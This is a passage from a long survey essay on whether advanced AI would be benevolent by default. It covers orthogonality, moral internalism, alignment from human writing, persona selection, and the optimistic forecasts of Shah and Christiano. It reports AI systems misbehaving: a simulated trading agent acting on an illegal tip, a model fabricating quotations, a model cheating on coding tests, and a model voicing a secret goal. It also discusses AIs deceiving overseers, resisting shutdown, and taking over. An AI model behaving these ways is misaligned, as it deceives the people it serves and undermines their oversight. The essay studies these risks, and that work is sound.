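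Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), applies the pessimists' distinction between knowing and caring to an AI's view of its own goals. An AI that wants only to make paperclips may be able to reconsider that goal, but it has no motive to change it, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. This also answers Müller and Cannon's question about the Go program. The program would act on the fact about the off switch because that fact helps it win, and it would ignore the thought that some things matter more than Go because that thought doesn't help it win.

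Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. His better suggestion is that humans and AIs may differ, because an AI's goals come from a process that has little to do with its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to score well on almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing programs have become highly skilled at collecting points by moving in circles forever.

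Dung takes the reward to determine the system's final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's barn-painting AI, which could end up with any of several preferences, suggests that the reward determines the goal less strictly. But in both accounts training shapes the goal, and the AI can become more skilful without the goal getting any better. Dung leaves open whether developers could use such varied rewards to produce an AI that can handle every kind of real-world task. If only certain goals can support that much ability, the orthogonality thesis would be weaker than it looks.

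Müller and Cannon conclude only that the usual argument for existential risk from AI is unsound. They don't claim that a superintelligence would be good, and they acknowledge that they may have made a mistake. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. Their paper therefore gives readers no basis for estimating how likely friendly AI is.

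### Internalism and the amoralist

Dung also examines a shorter argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström. If there are moral truths, if a superintelligence would know them, and if moral judgement always motivates, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally, whatever goals its developers gave it.

Dung cites a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers to show that these views are fairly popular. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The argument needs both views, and if the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung says that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true.

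Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many also accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A man may sincerely judge that he ought to give his bonus to charity, feel motivated to do so, and still buy a car. For the argument to work, moral judgement must motivate the AI strongly enough to override all its other motives.

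Dung's main objection applies even to the strong version. He considers the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong but isn't bothered by it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that she isn't sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong, perhaps because by "wrong" she only means what other people call wrong. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict how any particular mind will behave. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it never really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks isn't comforting.

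The argument runs into trouble under either definition of discovering a moral truth. If discovery includes being moved by the truth, intelligence may not be enough, because the clever professor isn't moved. If it only means getting the answers right, an AI could discover every moral truth and not act on any of them. A Kantian can call the professor irrational, but she may still be highly capable at other things, such as engineering.

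### Do clever minds need empathy?

A less abstract version of the view starts from how people and societies develop. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reports that some scholars expect superintelligence to be benevolent because humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Dung names Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

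These comparisons are between groups of humans. They may show that learning makes people kinder when they already have human feelings and a human upbringing, but they tell us much less about a mind with neither. Many scientists also had reason to oppose the Nazis whatever their moral insight, because the Nazis persecuted them. But Yampolskiy goes too far when he says that the orthogonality thesis directly demonstrates that superintelligence need not be benevolent, because the thesis is part of what the two sides dispute.

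Dung discusses a more specific proposal from the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton points to psychopaths, whose lack of moral concern goes together with other deficits in thinking. If he is right, moral sensitivity could be a deep feature of any system with high general intelligence, and hard to remove without damaging the rest of the system. His argument is about how likely an immoral superintelligence is, not whether one is possible, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Caplan and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, both point out that the thesis only establishes what is possible.

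Dung again answers that an AI could be very sensitive to moral considerations without caring about them. This shows that Railton's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but it could still be true. Experiments are needed to find out whether the sensitivity and the concern develop together.

In the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), one commenter made the bolder claim that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because a mind without it misses too much. The commenter argued that two parties who cooperate can both keep gaining indefinitely, so an AI that wiped out humanity for a quick gain would lose a much larger one. Özkural (2014) argues similarly in *Godseed* that selfishness is irrational because a species whose members collaborate can achieve more than any individual, and he gives science as an example.

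Another commenter asked the defender how much empathy he had for *E. coli*. He answered that he had none, because he couldn't cooperate with a bacterium. That concedes most of the objection, since a superintelligence might have as little use for us. Others brought up psychopaths who do well by cooperating when it suits them. The defender replied that no psychopath is intelligent enough, or lives long enough, to suffer the full consequences. That reply protects his claim, but it also means that no human case could count against it.

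Some commenters appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle assumes that the stronger party must either trade with the weaker one or leave it alone. Suppose an AI would gain nothing by ignoring a town and 10 units a year by trading with it. If it could instead spend 100 units once to take the town's land and power supply, and run machines there that produce 500 units a year, it would gain more by getting rid of the town. Trading with people who think slowly might also use more resources than it brought in.

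Chalmers argues that the economist Robin Hanson's plan to keep the peace between humans and AIs through contracts and laws still depends on AIs having suitable motives. Humans may not have enough to offer, he says, and AIs much more powerful than us may have little reason to respect our legal system. He compares this to what has often happened when invading societies met indigenous ones.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. The AI might find that doing so serves its other aims, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that without deliberate design these are either insufficient or unlikely. An AI that cooperates only to serve its other aims is a particularly poor candidate for friendliness, because it has a reason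 to stop once it no longer needs help.

### A moral AI might not favour humans

Even if there are moral truths and a superintelligence finds them and acts on them, it might not be friendly, because what is right might not be good for humans.

Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments, for instance in an evolutionary framework, that human extinction is "ethically the best solution", and that a superintelligence might reach that conclusion. They add that extinction might not involve harming anyone, and that they don't wish to advocate it. Chalmers thinks that replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad from our point of view, but that there is a case for calling it good overall if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Yampolskiy reports that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings.

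Suppose, for example, that the moral truth is that we ought to produce as much happiness as possible, and that the resources needed to keep one person happy could run a thousand equally happy digital minds. An AI that acted on this truth would have a strong reason to replace eight billion people with eight trillion digital minds. If the moral truth includes a right not to be killed, the AI would have to leave people alive, but it might not let them keep using so many resources.

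Özkural is very confident that intelligence helps with ethics. In his paper, he looks for goals that any civilised being could accept and that don't put humans at the centre, such as spreading life and culture, increasing the number of free minds and increasing wisdom. Yet he finds that even goals that seem benevolent may pose significant risks. His remedies include limits on how independently an AI can act, which would take deliberate effort.

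Even a moral AI that valued every human life might take decisions away from us. The online magazine Mindplex describes an anthropologist called Eve who visits a tribe, the Humanos, that proudly practises child sacrifice. She might call the police to stop it, although the elders are sure they know better. A superintelligence that studied human culture might see us much as Eve sees the Humanos. For example, people kill tens of billions of animals a year for food, and an AI that judged this a great wrong might end it whatever we thought.

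Price and Vold raise the same difficulty when discussing safety in *Living with artificial intelligence*. They write that we want powerful machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, because many of us fall well short morally. They also consider whether such machines would end up policing human values, and how much autonomy we would give up for safety.

If greater intelligence brings moral goodness, human survival looks more secure than human control. Most moral views that people take seriously forbid killing those who want to live, so if the moral truth resembles them, a moral superintelligence would probably spare us. Far fewer require humans to stay in charge, especially if we often use our power badly. Two forecasters who agree that a superintelligence would act rightly could therefore still give different chances of a good outcome, because one counts a world justly run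 by machines as a success and the other counts it as the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

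## The view that AI learns human values from human writing

An AI might also learn its values from people instead of discovering them by reasoning. People write constantly about what is kind, unfair or dangerous, so a language model has to form ideas of help and harm much like ours to predict their writing well in pretraining. Supporters of this view think that later training, even if fairly light, can make those ideas guide what the AI does. Their view doesn't require moral truths to exist or intelligence alone to make an AI good. It does require training on human writing, so it doesn't apply to an AI trained only on chess games.

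### Concepts that many learners share

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gave an early version of the argument, two years before ChatGPT. Wentworth asked what would happen if AI kept improving through more data and computing power while researchers tried out designs and kept whatever worked. He thought an aligned AI was a plausible result, though not a likely one.

He began by imagining a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so in one sense it contains their values. But nobody could locate those values in the simulation, so nobody could use it to build an AI that pursues them. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough, and the AI must also represent human values in some compact form that later training can use.

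Neural networks do form compact representations of other complicated things. A network that has only learned to predict may contain one neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Networks with different designs and trained on different data also form such representations. Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. The exact position of each molecule in an oak doesn't help predict events a mile away, because random disturbances wipe out its effects. Other facts about the oak do help predict distant events, and a learner with limited capacity keeps those and discards the rest.

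Wentworth argued that human values could be a natural concept even though evolution put them together piece by piece. Trees are also a messy product of evolution, and "tree" is still a natural concept. He thought "human" was one too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple representation of human values. He later gave at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure about human values themselves. An AI could have clear concepts of friendship, pain and freedom without having a single concept of how people weigh them against one another.

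### How a concept could become a goal

An AI that has a concept of human values may still not pursue them, just as the pessimists' swindler understands very well what his victim wants but doesn't act in the victim's interest. Wentworth hoped that pursuing human values might be the easiest thing for the AI to learn. Developers train an AI on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers, but these data are always an imperfect guide to people's values. If the AI already has a concept of human values, it may be able to score well simply by using that concept. It would then have learned to pursue the values themselves, even though the data only approximated them.

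For this to work, the data must be good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal how the developers collected it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "what really helps the user" predicts 90% of the ratings and "what these raters approve of" predicts 97%. In a sample of 20 ratings, the second rule gets only one or two more right, so training may well settle on the idea of helping that the AI already has. In a sample of 20,000, it gets about 1,400 more right, and training will favour an AI that has learned the raters' blind spots. Wentworth admitted that there might be no amount or quality of data that avoids both problems.

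He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success, assuming the AI did represent human values simply. Multiplying by his 70% gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%. He most expected the step to fail through deception, in a broad sense that doesn't require the AI to intend it. As in Karnofsky's argument about mistaken judges, people who keep whichever AIs seem to behave well select for AIs that look good.

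Readers of the post suggested that training an AI on people's statements about their values could also fail because the concept that best fits the data is "what people say about their values", not the values themselves. This objection is even more pressing for language models, because nearly everything they learn in pretraining comes from what people say.

Wentworth roughly halved his estimate for the long term. An AI aligned in this way would have to align its successors, and nobody could be sure that it was aligned itself. But he thought that if this kind of alignment did work, it would work unusually well. An AI with a basically correct model of human values could design its successor without making the model's errors worse, whereas an AI that had learned to look good might design a successor that was even better at looking good.

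His baseline, like Karnofsky's, is close to ordinary product work. He also suggested that researchers might find a network's internal representation of human values and use it directly, but that would count as deliberate effort.

### The case from today's assistants

By 2025, people could argue from the behaviour of real AI assistants. Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, said he was fairly but not fully convinced that AIs were coming to do what their developers intend. As companies applied more reinforcement learning, the models got better at following instructions rather than developing strange goals. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his job in AI safety that December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

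Garriga-Alonso claimed that it is very hard to make a model dishonest or evil just by prompting it, and that doing so requires retraining. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, had reported an apparent counterexample. In a simulation, an AI trading agent received an illegal tip about a merger while colleagues pressed it for profits, and it bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thought the agent had inferred that its managers wanted both the trade and the ability to deny it. He pointed out that the rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it.

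That is good evidence that the agent followed instructions, but much weaker evidence that it was good. An employee who commits fraud because he thinks his boss would like it is obedient but not honest.

Other people had found AI models less honest. One reader asked ChatGPT for quotations from a PDF that it apparently couldn't read. It invented some, and when he asked for real ones, it invented more. Garriga-Alonso saw this more as unreliability than as deliberate deceit, though he counted it as slight evidence against his view. Another reader cited Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when told to say if a task was impossible. This is harder for Garriga-Alonso to explain, because the prompt made clear what the user wanted.

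Garriga-Alonso argued that the good behaviour arises because models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and later training quickly pushes them towards the good. He described a "basin of alignment", in which an AI that starts out roughly right would need only ordinary correction to get the rest of the way, much as a ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Developers could then use each model to help supervise and align the next.

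Whether this works depends on how many faults the supervision catches. Suppose a model has ten faults, and each new generation inherits its predecessor's faults and adds two. If supervision removes half of the inherited faults each time, the number falls to seven, then 5.5, and levels off at four. If it removes none, the number rises to twelve, then fourteen, and keeps rising. Faults that the supervising model shares, or that a new model hides well, accumulate as in the second case.

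Garriga-Alonso thought the biggest objection was that AIs might not yet be clever enough to try to take over. He answered that they weren't clever enough to hide such plans either, and that nobody had found any in their written reasoning. A reader compared AIs to a chess program, which doesn't aim for good endgames until it can tell which endgames are good. Garriga-Alonso replied that models had read all about why an AI might seek power, so they should at least have considered it by then. He wrote this in November 2025, so it isn't evidence about the more capable models of 2026.

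His baseline includes some effort. He wanted developers to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment" and to watch for warning signs. He expected today's methods to be enough, which is compatible with thinking that AI would go badly without them.

### Choosing among human norms

Harry Law's *Alignment By Default?* (Cosmos Institute, 2026) explains in more detail how text could supply values. People use language to do more than state facts. A promise commits the speaker to something, an accusation calls for an answer, and an excuse implies that there was a standard to meet. To predict what comes after a broken promise, a model has to learn how people treat broken promises. Law calls the result a normative prior, meaning a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas such as help and harm are related.

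On this account, a base model, which has had only pretraining, can already write helpful or unhelpful replies, depending on the prompt. Post-training makes the helpful ones its usual response, so it doesn't have to teach the model what helpfulness is. Law concludes that we should expect language models to be partly aligned by default. He accepts that intelligence and goals can vary independently in principle, but thinks the orthogonality thesis is misleading about the systems companies are building.

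Law's boldest suggestion is that a language model may be unable to learn these norms while remaining indifferent to them, because its skill consists in using them. The swindler is a problem for this idea too, because he uses the norms of promising well enough to be believed and still breaks his promises. Law also argues that if orthogonality applied strongly to language models, we should by now have seen more failures in deployed models that were clearly catastrophic. But such failures could also be rare because current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever their goals.

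Law's more direct evidence includes a March 2026 study that tested how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players could return favours or retaliate, the base models predicted people better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The post-trained models did better in single-round games. This suggests that pretraining teaches models a lot about how people deal with one another. That includes how people take revenge, so the study doesn't show that what models learn is good.

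To show that his view can be tested, Law names two observations that would refute it:

- Changing how a prompt is framed makes no difference to how far a base model tends towards human behaviour.
- Post-training can align an AI that has never learned from human language, demonstrations or ratings as easily as it aligns a language model.

These are fair tests of whether human text contributes to alignment, but not of whether it contributes enough. Suppose pretraining on human text makes alignment ten times easier, but aligning a superintelligence is still too hard. Both tests would support Law's view, and people would still lose control.

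Law limits his claim in other ways. He says that bad actors can still turn a well-aligned model into a weapon, and that someone can use fairly little data to remove what post-training added. He also doesn't know whether the present pattern will last. Like Garriga-Alonso, he relies on developers to do the post-training, and he hopes they will improve how they specify tasks, review work and reward honest reports of failure.

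### A model that can play any part

A model that can write the words of any character need not share any character's values, just as an actor who can convincingly play both a saint and a murderer need not be a saint. Law raises this objection himself and replies that a model trained on the full range of human moral life has taken in the structure that makes post-training work. That is a reason to think developers can get a model to behave well, but it leaves open what values the model would act on without their direction.

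Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they suggest thinking of a language model as an author or actor who can produce a huge range of characters. The "Assistant" that users talk to is one of these characters, and post-training selects and refines it. If this describes the AI completely, a developer who gives the Assistant good values has aligned the AI.

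They are unsure whether this explanation is complete. The model may be like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. At the other extreme, it may be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in pursuit of a goal that none of them has. For example, if a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to bring out whichever character held a particular user's attention. There might also be a human-like actor behind the Assistant who distorts the part, like someone playing Hamlet who uses the role to demand higher pay for actors.

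One of their experiments shows that post-training can affect what a model writes outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a probability question about dice, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, which meant writing the result of the toss. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The same preference appeared across many versions of the test, while the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

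In this case the Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced text that wasn't the Assistant's, in a harmless direction. But a developer who studied only how the Assistant talks would have missed this influence. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which picture is right.

### Human writing contains human vices

People write about cruelty, fraud and revenge as well as kindness, and a model learns to predict all of it. Law accepts this and says that models "inherit all of us". He thinks the faults of current models, such as bluffing, flattery and cutting corners, resemble those of overworked and poorly supervised employees, and he interprets the reported misconduct of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way. He believes better instructions, supervision and incentives would help with models as they do with people.

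Familiar vices may be easier to recognise than alien goals, but they aren't necessarily less dangerous. Ordinary human ambition has produced many tyrants. The usual remedies also work partly because a dishonest employee, unlike an AI, can't make many copies of himself. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22* sets Law's essay beside the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that everyday misbehaviour in current models could become catastrophic if developers don't fix it.

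Some of the AI characters in human writing are also bad role models. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model finished it with "making paperclips". They think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged that goal, so the model probably picked it up from stories about dangerous AI. They recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, and early experiments suggest that this can help.

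Some traits that developers want in an AI are rare even among good people. For example, developers want to be able to shut down an AI or change its values, but most people strongly object to being killed or brainwashed, and we don't think worse of them for it. An AI that learned to react like a decent human might therefore resist, even if it learned from the writing of admirable people.

### Does a safe AI need to be like us?

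In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith is cautiously sympathetic to the idea that human text helps. He points out that AIs learn what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean very early in their development, which makes these ideas more likely to shape their motives. He accepts that an AI could understand the ideas without caring about them.

This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes as widely as possible, because they had no concept of genes. But developers who want an honest AI start with a system that already has the concept of honesty. Carlsmith also complains that people who count every strange chatbot outburst as evidence that alignment is hard often refuse to count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier than they thought.

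He still finds it plausible that AIs will have quite alien motives, and he finds some of the private reasoning that researchers have published from AI models creepy. But he doesn't think this makes disaster inevitable, because an AI can be strange in many ways and still be safe. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would make, such as taking a carefully altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, but they can be reliable enough for ordinary use.

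Like Karnofsky, Carlsmith sets a lower standard than perfect values. He thinks an AI needs perfect values only if it is going to run the world. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as copying themselves to outside computers or resisting shutdown. Two people may draw the line between honesty and dishonesty in slightly different places and both be trustworthy. An AI's idea of honesty could likewise differ a little from ours without causing a catastrophe. So even if Yudkowsky is right that human values are fragile, an AI's willingness to accept human control may not be as fragile.

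The standard objection to relying on refusals, made by Byrnes, is that a system determined to get a result will use any means that nobody has ruled out. For instance, an AI that refuses to copy itself might persuade an employee to make the copy. This problem is one reason Carlsmith would rather developers avoid giving AIs long-term goals of their own, beyond those needed to follow instructions safely.

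He assumes much more deliberate effort than Garriga-Alonso does. His plan requires developers to make sure that AIs follow instructions in training, to rule out scheming, to study how good behaviour carries over to new situations, and to write instructions that forbid seizing power. If human text has given AIs useful concepts, that work should be easier, but he doesn't suggest that developers can skip it.

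### When reinforcement learning outweighs the text

Human writing may matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects this because he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. Marks and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can teach an AI to pursue a goal skilfully without human examples. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from scratch, and nothing about their play comes from a human character.

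They also give a reason why language models might be different. Once a model can imitate people who pursue goals, training can adapt that ability instead of building a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Training is most likely to adapt the ability when a human-like character could do the tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. It is less likely to do so if developers train an AI to run hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

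Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that thinking of the AI as a character remained just as useful for predicting its behaviour. They present this only as an intuition, and they expect that much more post-training would give other kinds of goal-seeking more opportunity to develop. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader called this an especially important question and pointed to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which training AIs to act as agents starts to affect them significantly once it uses more computing power than pretraining.

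The amount of reinforcement learning may matter less than what it rewards. An AI that gets high scores by solving problems honestly can stay in character as a decent assistant, while one that gets them by tampering with tests is learning to act like a cheat. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that bad behavior learned in one narrow area can spread to the rest of a model's conduct.

### What is left for developers to do

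Nobody in this debate thinks that pretraining alone produces friendly AI. Even Law says it takes very little effort to get unsafe text out of a base model. A base model can take on many characters, and someone has to choose which one the public will use.

If Law is right, though, choosing a character is much easier than creating one. A company that cared only about sales would still want a polite and competent assistant, and it might get a fairly decent one as a side effect, because in human writing those traits often go with honesty and concern for others. The view therefore raises the chance of success most at the baseline of ordinary product work, but by less if the characters that sell best aren't the good ones. Some customers prefer an assistant that always agrees with them, and human writing contains many flatterers that a company could choose as its model.

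## The view that ordinary development will correct the faults

If a company gives its assistant a flattering or careless character, customers may complain, and the company can change it. Some researchers think that such corrections, repeated over many years, are most of what friendly AI needs, and that AI can turn out well without a special campaign by people who worry about humanity's long-term future. They argue that developers make AI more capable in small steps, so they find each fault while it is still minor. Developers also want products that behave well, and nobody at an AI company wants to die in a disaster, so they fix the faults they find.

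Rohin Shah first argued this in public as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He now leads Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

### What Shah's 90% meant

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Shah in August 2019 and published the exchange as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Asya Bergal asked how likely he thought it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". Shah said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, although he complained that this felt far too confident when nobody can predict the future. He has said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%.

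Later in the conversation he said he was imagining that the AI safety field vanishes but its existing work remains, as do conscientious AI researchers who never belonged to the field. He expected those researchers to notice and correct failures. He was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own, so an obedient AI that served a dictator would not count against his 90%.

The estimate changed as people repeated it. Bergal (2019) gave a one-line version that October in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, and Shah reworded it in his newsletter a few months later. Both versions differ from what he had described, as does the summary that AI Impacts put above the transcript. Several of these versions mention longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future.

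| Version | What counts as success | What effort is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | Things go well | Additional safety research by "us" |
| Shah's scenario in the interview | People are "still fine" | The whole safety field, except its past work |
| AI Impacts' summary | AI does not cause human extinction by working against people | Additional intervention by current longtermists |
| Bergal's post | AI systems are safe | "Additional intervention" |
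| Shah's newsletter | AI does not cause an existential catastrophe | Additional intervention by longtermists |

The scenario Shah considered in the interview removes today's safety teams but still assumes more effort than a firm would make if it cared only about sales. Someone who read only Bergal's post could easily think he expected AI to be safe with no effort at all, a baseline he never considered. The versions about longtermists can mislead in the opposite direction, because they suggest that today's safety teams carry on and so imply more effort than the scenario assumes.

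The meaning of success also varies, because avoiding an existential catastrophe is a higher standard than avoiding extinction.

### Why he expected faults to show early

Shah's main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. Weak systems would fail in small ways before any system was strong enough to fail fatally, and developers would learn from the small failures. He knew that others expected developers to make superficial fixes and carry on. As a counterexample, he cited the large amount of research on fairness that followed once someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly.

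The example supports Shah only in part. Researchers did respond, but companies kept using the unfair systems in the meantime. Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The same trade-off would be much worse with a system that might try to seize power.

Shah also thought that an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, since otherwise they would notice and switch it off. He would therefore be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier AI attempting deception. Bergal asked whether developers might mistake such an attempt for an ordinary malfunction. Shah found that idea strange but admitted he had no particular argument against it.

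He considered his other reasons weaker. He expected, as Wentworth later did, that more capable AIs would use concepts closer to ours, which would make them easier to inspect. He also doubted that a trained AI would divide neatly into a goal and an all-purpose intelligence that serves it. People don't, and others can often talk them out of a goal. He said this mostly reduced his confidence in the arguments for disaster and didn't give him a positive argument for safety.

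This argument depends on progress being gradual. Shah put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted this number even less than his others. If the total risk is 10%, as he estimated, the chance of such a jump can be at most about 14%, even if gradual progress carries no risk. If gradual progress carries a 5% risk, that limit falls to about 8%. Someone who gives a jump a 50% chance but otherwise agrees with Shah must put the total risk at 35% or more.

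Robin Hanson, whom AI Impacts also interviewed, drew a stronger conclusion from the same expectation. In Shah's summary, Hanson wanted perhaps a hundred people to monitor the problem and thought most other work should wait until there was a concrete design. Waiting saves effort if there is enough time between seeing the design and needing the solution. Hanson expected advanced AI to take centuries, so waiting was reasonable on his timeline.

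### His position at Google DeepMind

Shah still thinks that a catastrophe from misaligned AI is unlikely. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, he said he had found no compelling argument that catastrophe would happen by default. He thought the arguments he had seen made it plausible enough to justify "a significant amount of effort" to prevent it, including his own career, but he saw large holes in all of them as arguments that it was likely.

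Karnofsky argues that mistaken human judges will accidentally train AIs to deceive. Shah agrees that this could easily happen and may even be likely. But developers don't use reinforcement learning on year-long tasks, and he expects the tasks to last a week, or at most a month. An AI trained this way should learn to cheat for a high score at the end of the week, which doesn't require taking over the world. Takeover makes sense for an AI with much longer-term goals. Shah can't rule out that short-term cheating would develop into such goals, but he doesn't think we should assume it. His argument will be weaker if developers train on longer tasks, which they have reason to do because customers would pay a great deal for an AI that could run a year-long project.

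Unlike Garriga-Alonso, Shah takes little comfort from the good behaviour of today's assistants. He was originally worried about AIs whose reasoning people could no longer follow, and at the time of the interview he thought developers had not yet built any. He could therefore infer little from success with current models about how developers would cope with later ones.

He expects many of the problems to appear in advance. For example, developers can already work on how to check an AI's answers on subjects that are hard for people. But he accepts that AIs will at some point become powerful enough to take over, and that an AI that knew when it had reached that point might behave well until then. Safety methods that worked before that point would have to keep working after it.

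Other researchers put the burden of proof on the optimists. In June 2026, Tom Reed interviewed the founder of Resolution, a new non-profit that works on neglected approaches to AI safety. The founder thought that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. The founder and Shah can both be right. If there is no good argument for either disaster or safety, people have to estimate the chance of disaster from weaker evidence, so it isn't surprising that they disagree.

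### Christiano's saving throws

Paul Christiano was also fairly optimistic in 2019, for a slightly different reason. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he described ways in which the argument for doom could fail. There might turn out to be no problem, there might be one that developers could handle with a little effort, or people might agree not to build the dangerous kind of AI. He thought each had a decent chance, and any one would be enough.

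He estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that a failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. These figures are expected losses of value, not probabilities of disaster. A 10% loss could mean a 10% chance of losing all of the future's value or a 20% chance of losing half of it.

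Part of his reasoning was that few problems can be this serious, because otherwise there would be no value left. A hundred problems that each removed a tenth of the future's value would leave about one part in 38,000. Readers of Shah's newsletter found this odd, and one of them imagined ten Death Stars all waiting to destroy the Earth. A world can contain many grave dangers, even if together they leave little of the future's value. Ten problems of this size would still leave about 35% of the value, so the argument also leaves room for several. It is sensible to plan for worlds in which the future isn't already hopeless, because our choices matter most there, but planning that way doesn't make disaster less likely.

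The idea of several saving throws is more persuasive, but how much they help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose there are three, each with a 50% chance of working (an invented figure). If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Now suppose the saving throws share a cause of failure. In half of possible worlds, AI's faults are easy to see, and each saving throw works 80% of the time. In the other half, the faults are hidden, and each works only 20% of the time. Each still has a 50% chance of working overall, but the chance that all three fail is now the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, which is 26%.

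| Number of saving throws | All fail, if independent | All fail, if they share a cause | All fail, if they always succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% | 50% |

If the saving throws were independent, two more would cut the risk from 12.5% to 3%. The risk would still be 16% with two more if they shared a cause, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from cases where faults are hidden. Real saving throws probably do share causes. For example, a sudden jump in ability would leave developers less time to notice a fault, repair it or agree to stop.

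One failure can also make another less likely. Christiano thought that proof that alignment was impossible would help people agree not to build dangerous AI, since nobody wants unaligned AI. Suppose solving alignment and agreeing to stop each have a 50% chance of success, but the chance of agreement rises to 70% if alignment fails. The chance that both fail is then 15%, compared with 25% if the two outcomes were independent.

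Christiano has since become much more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He thought AI might soon automate AI research and bring years of progress within months, which is close to the case where Shah's optimism also fails.

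Two months later Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". That estimate assumes very little caution, while the 15% allows for the caution he expects. Neither figure is directly comparable to his 2019 estimate, which was about value lost over the whole future. Still, he no longer seems to think that ordinary development alone has good odds.

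### Does the market favour safe AI?

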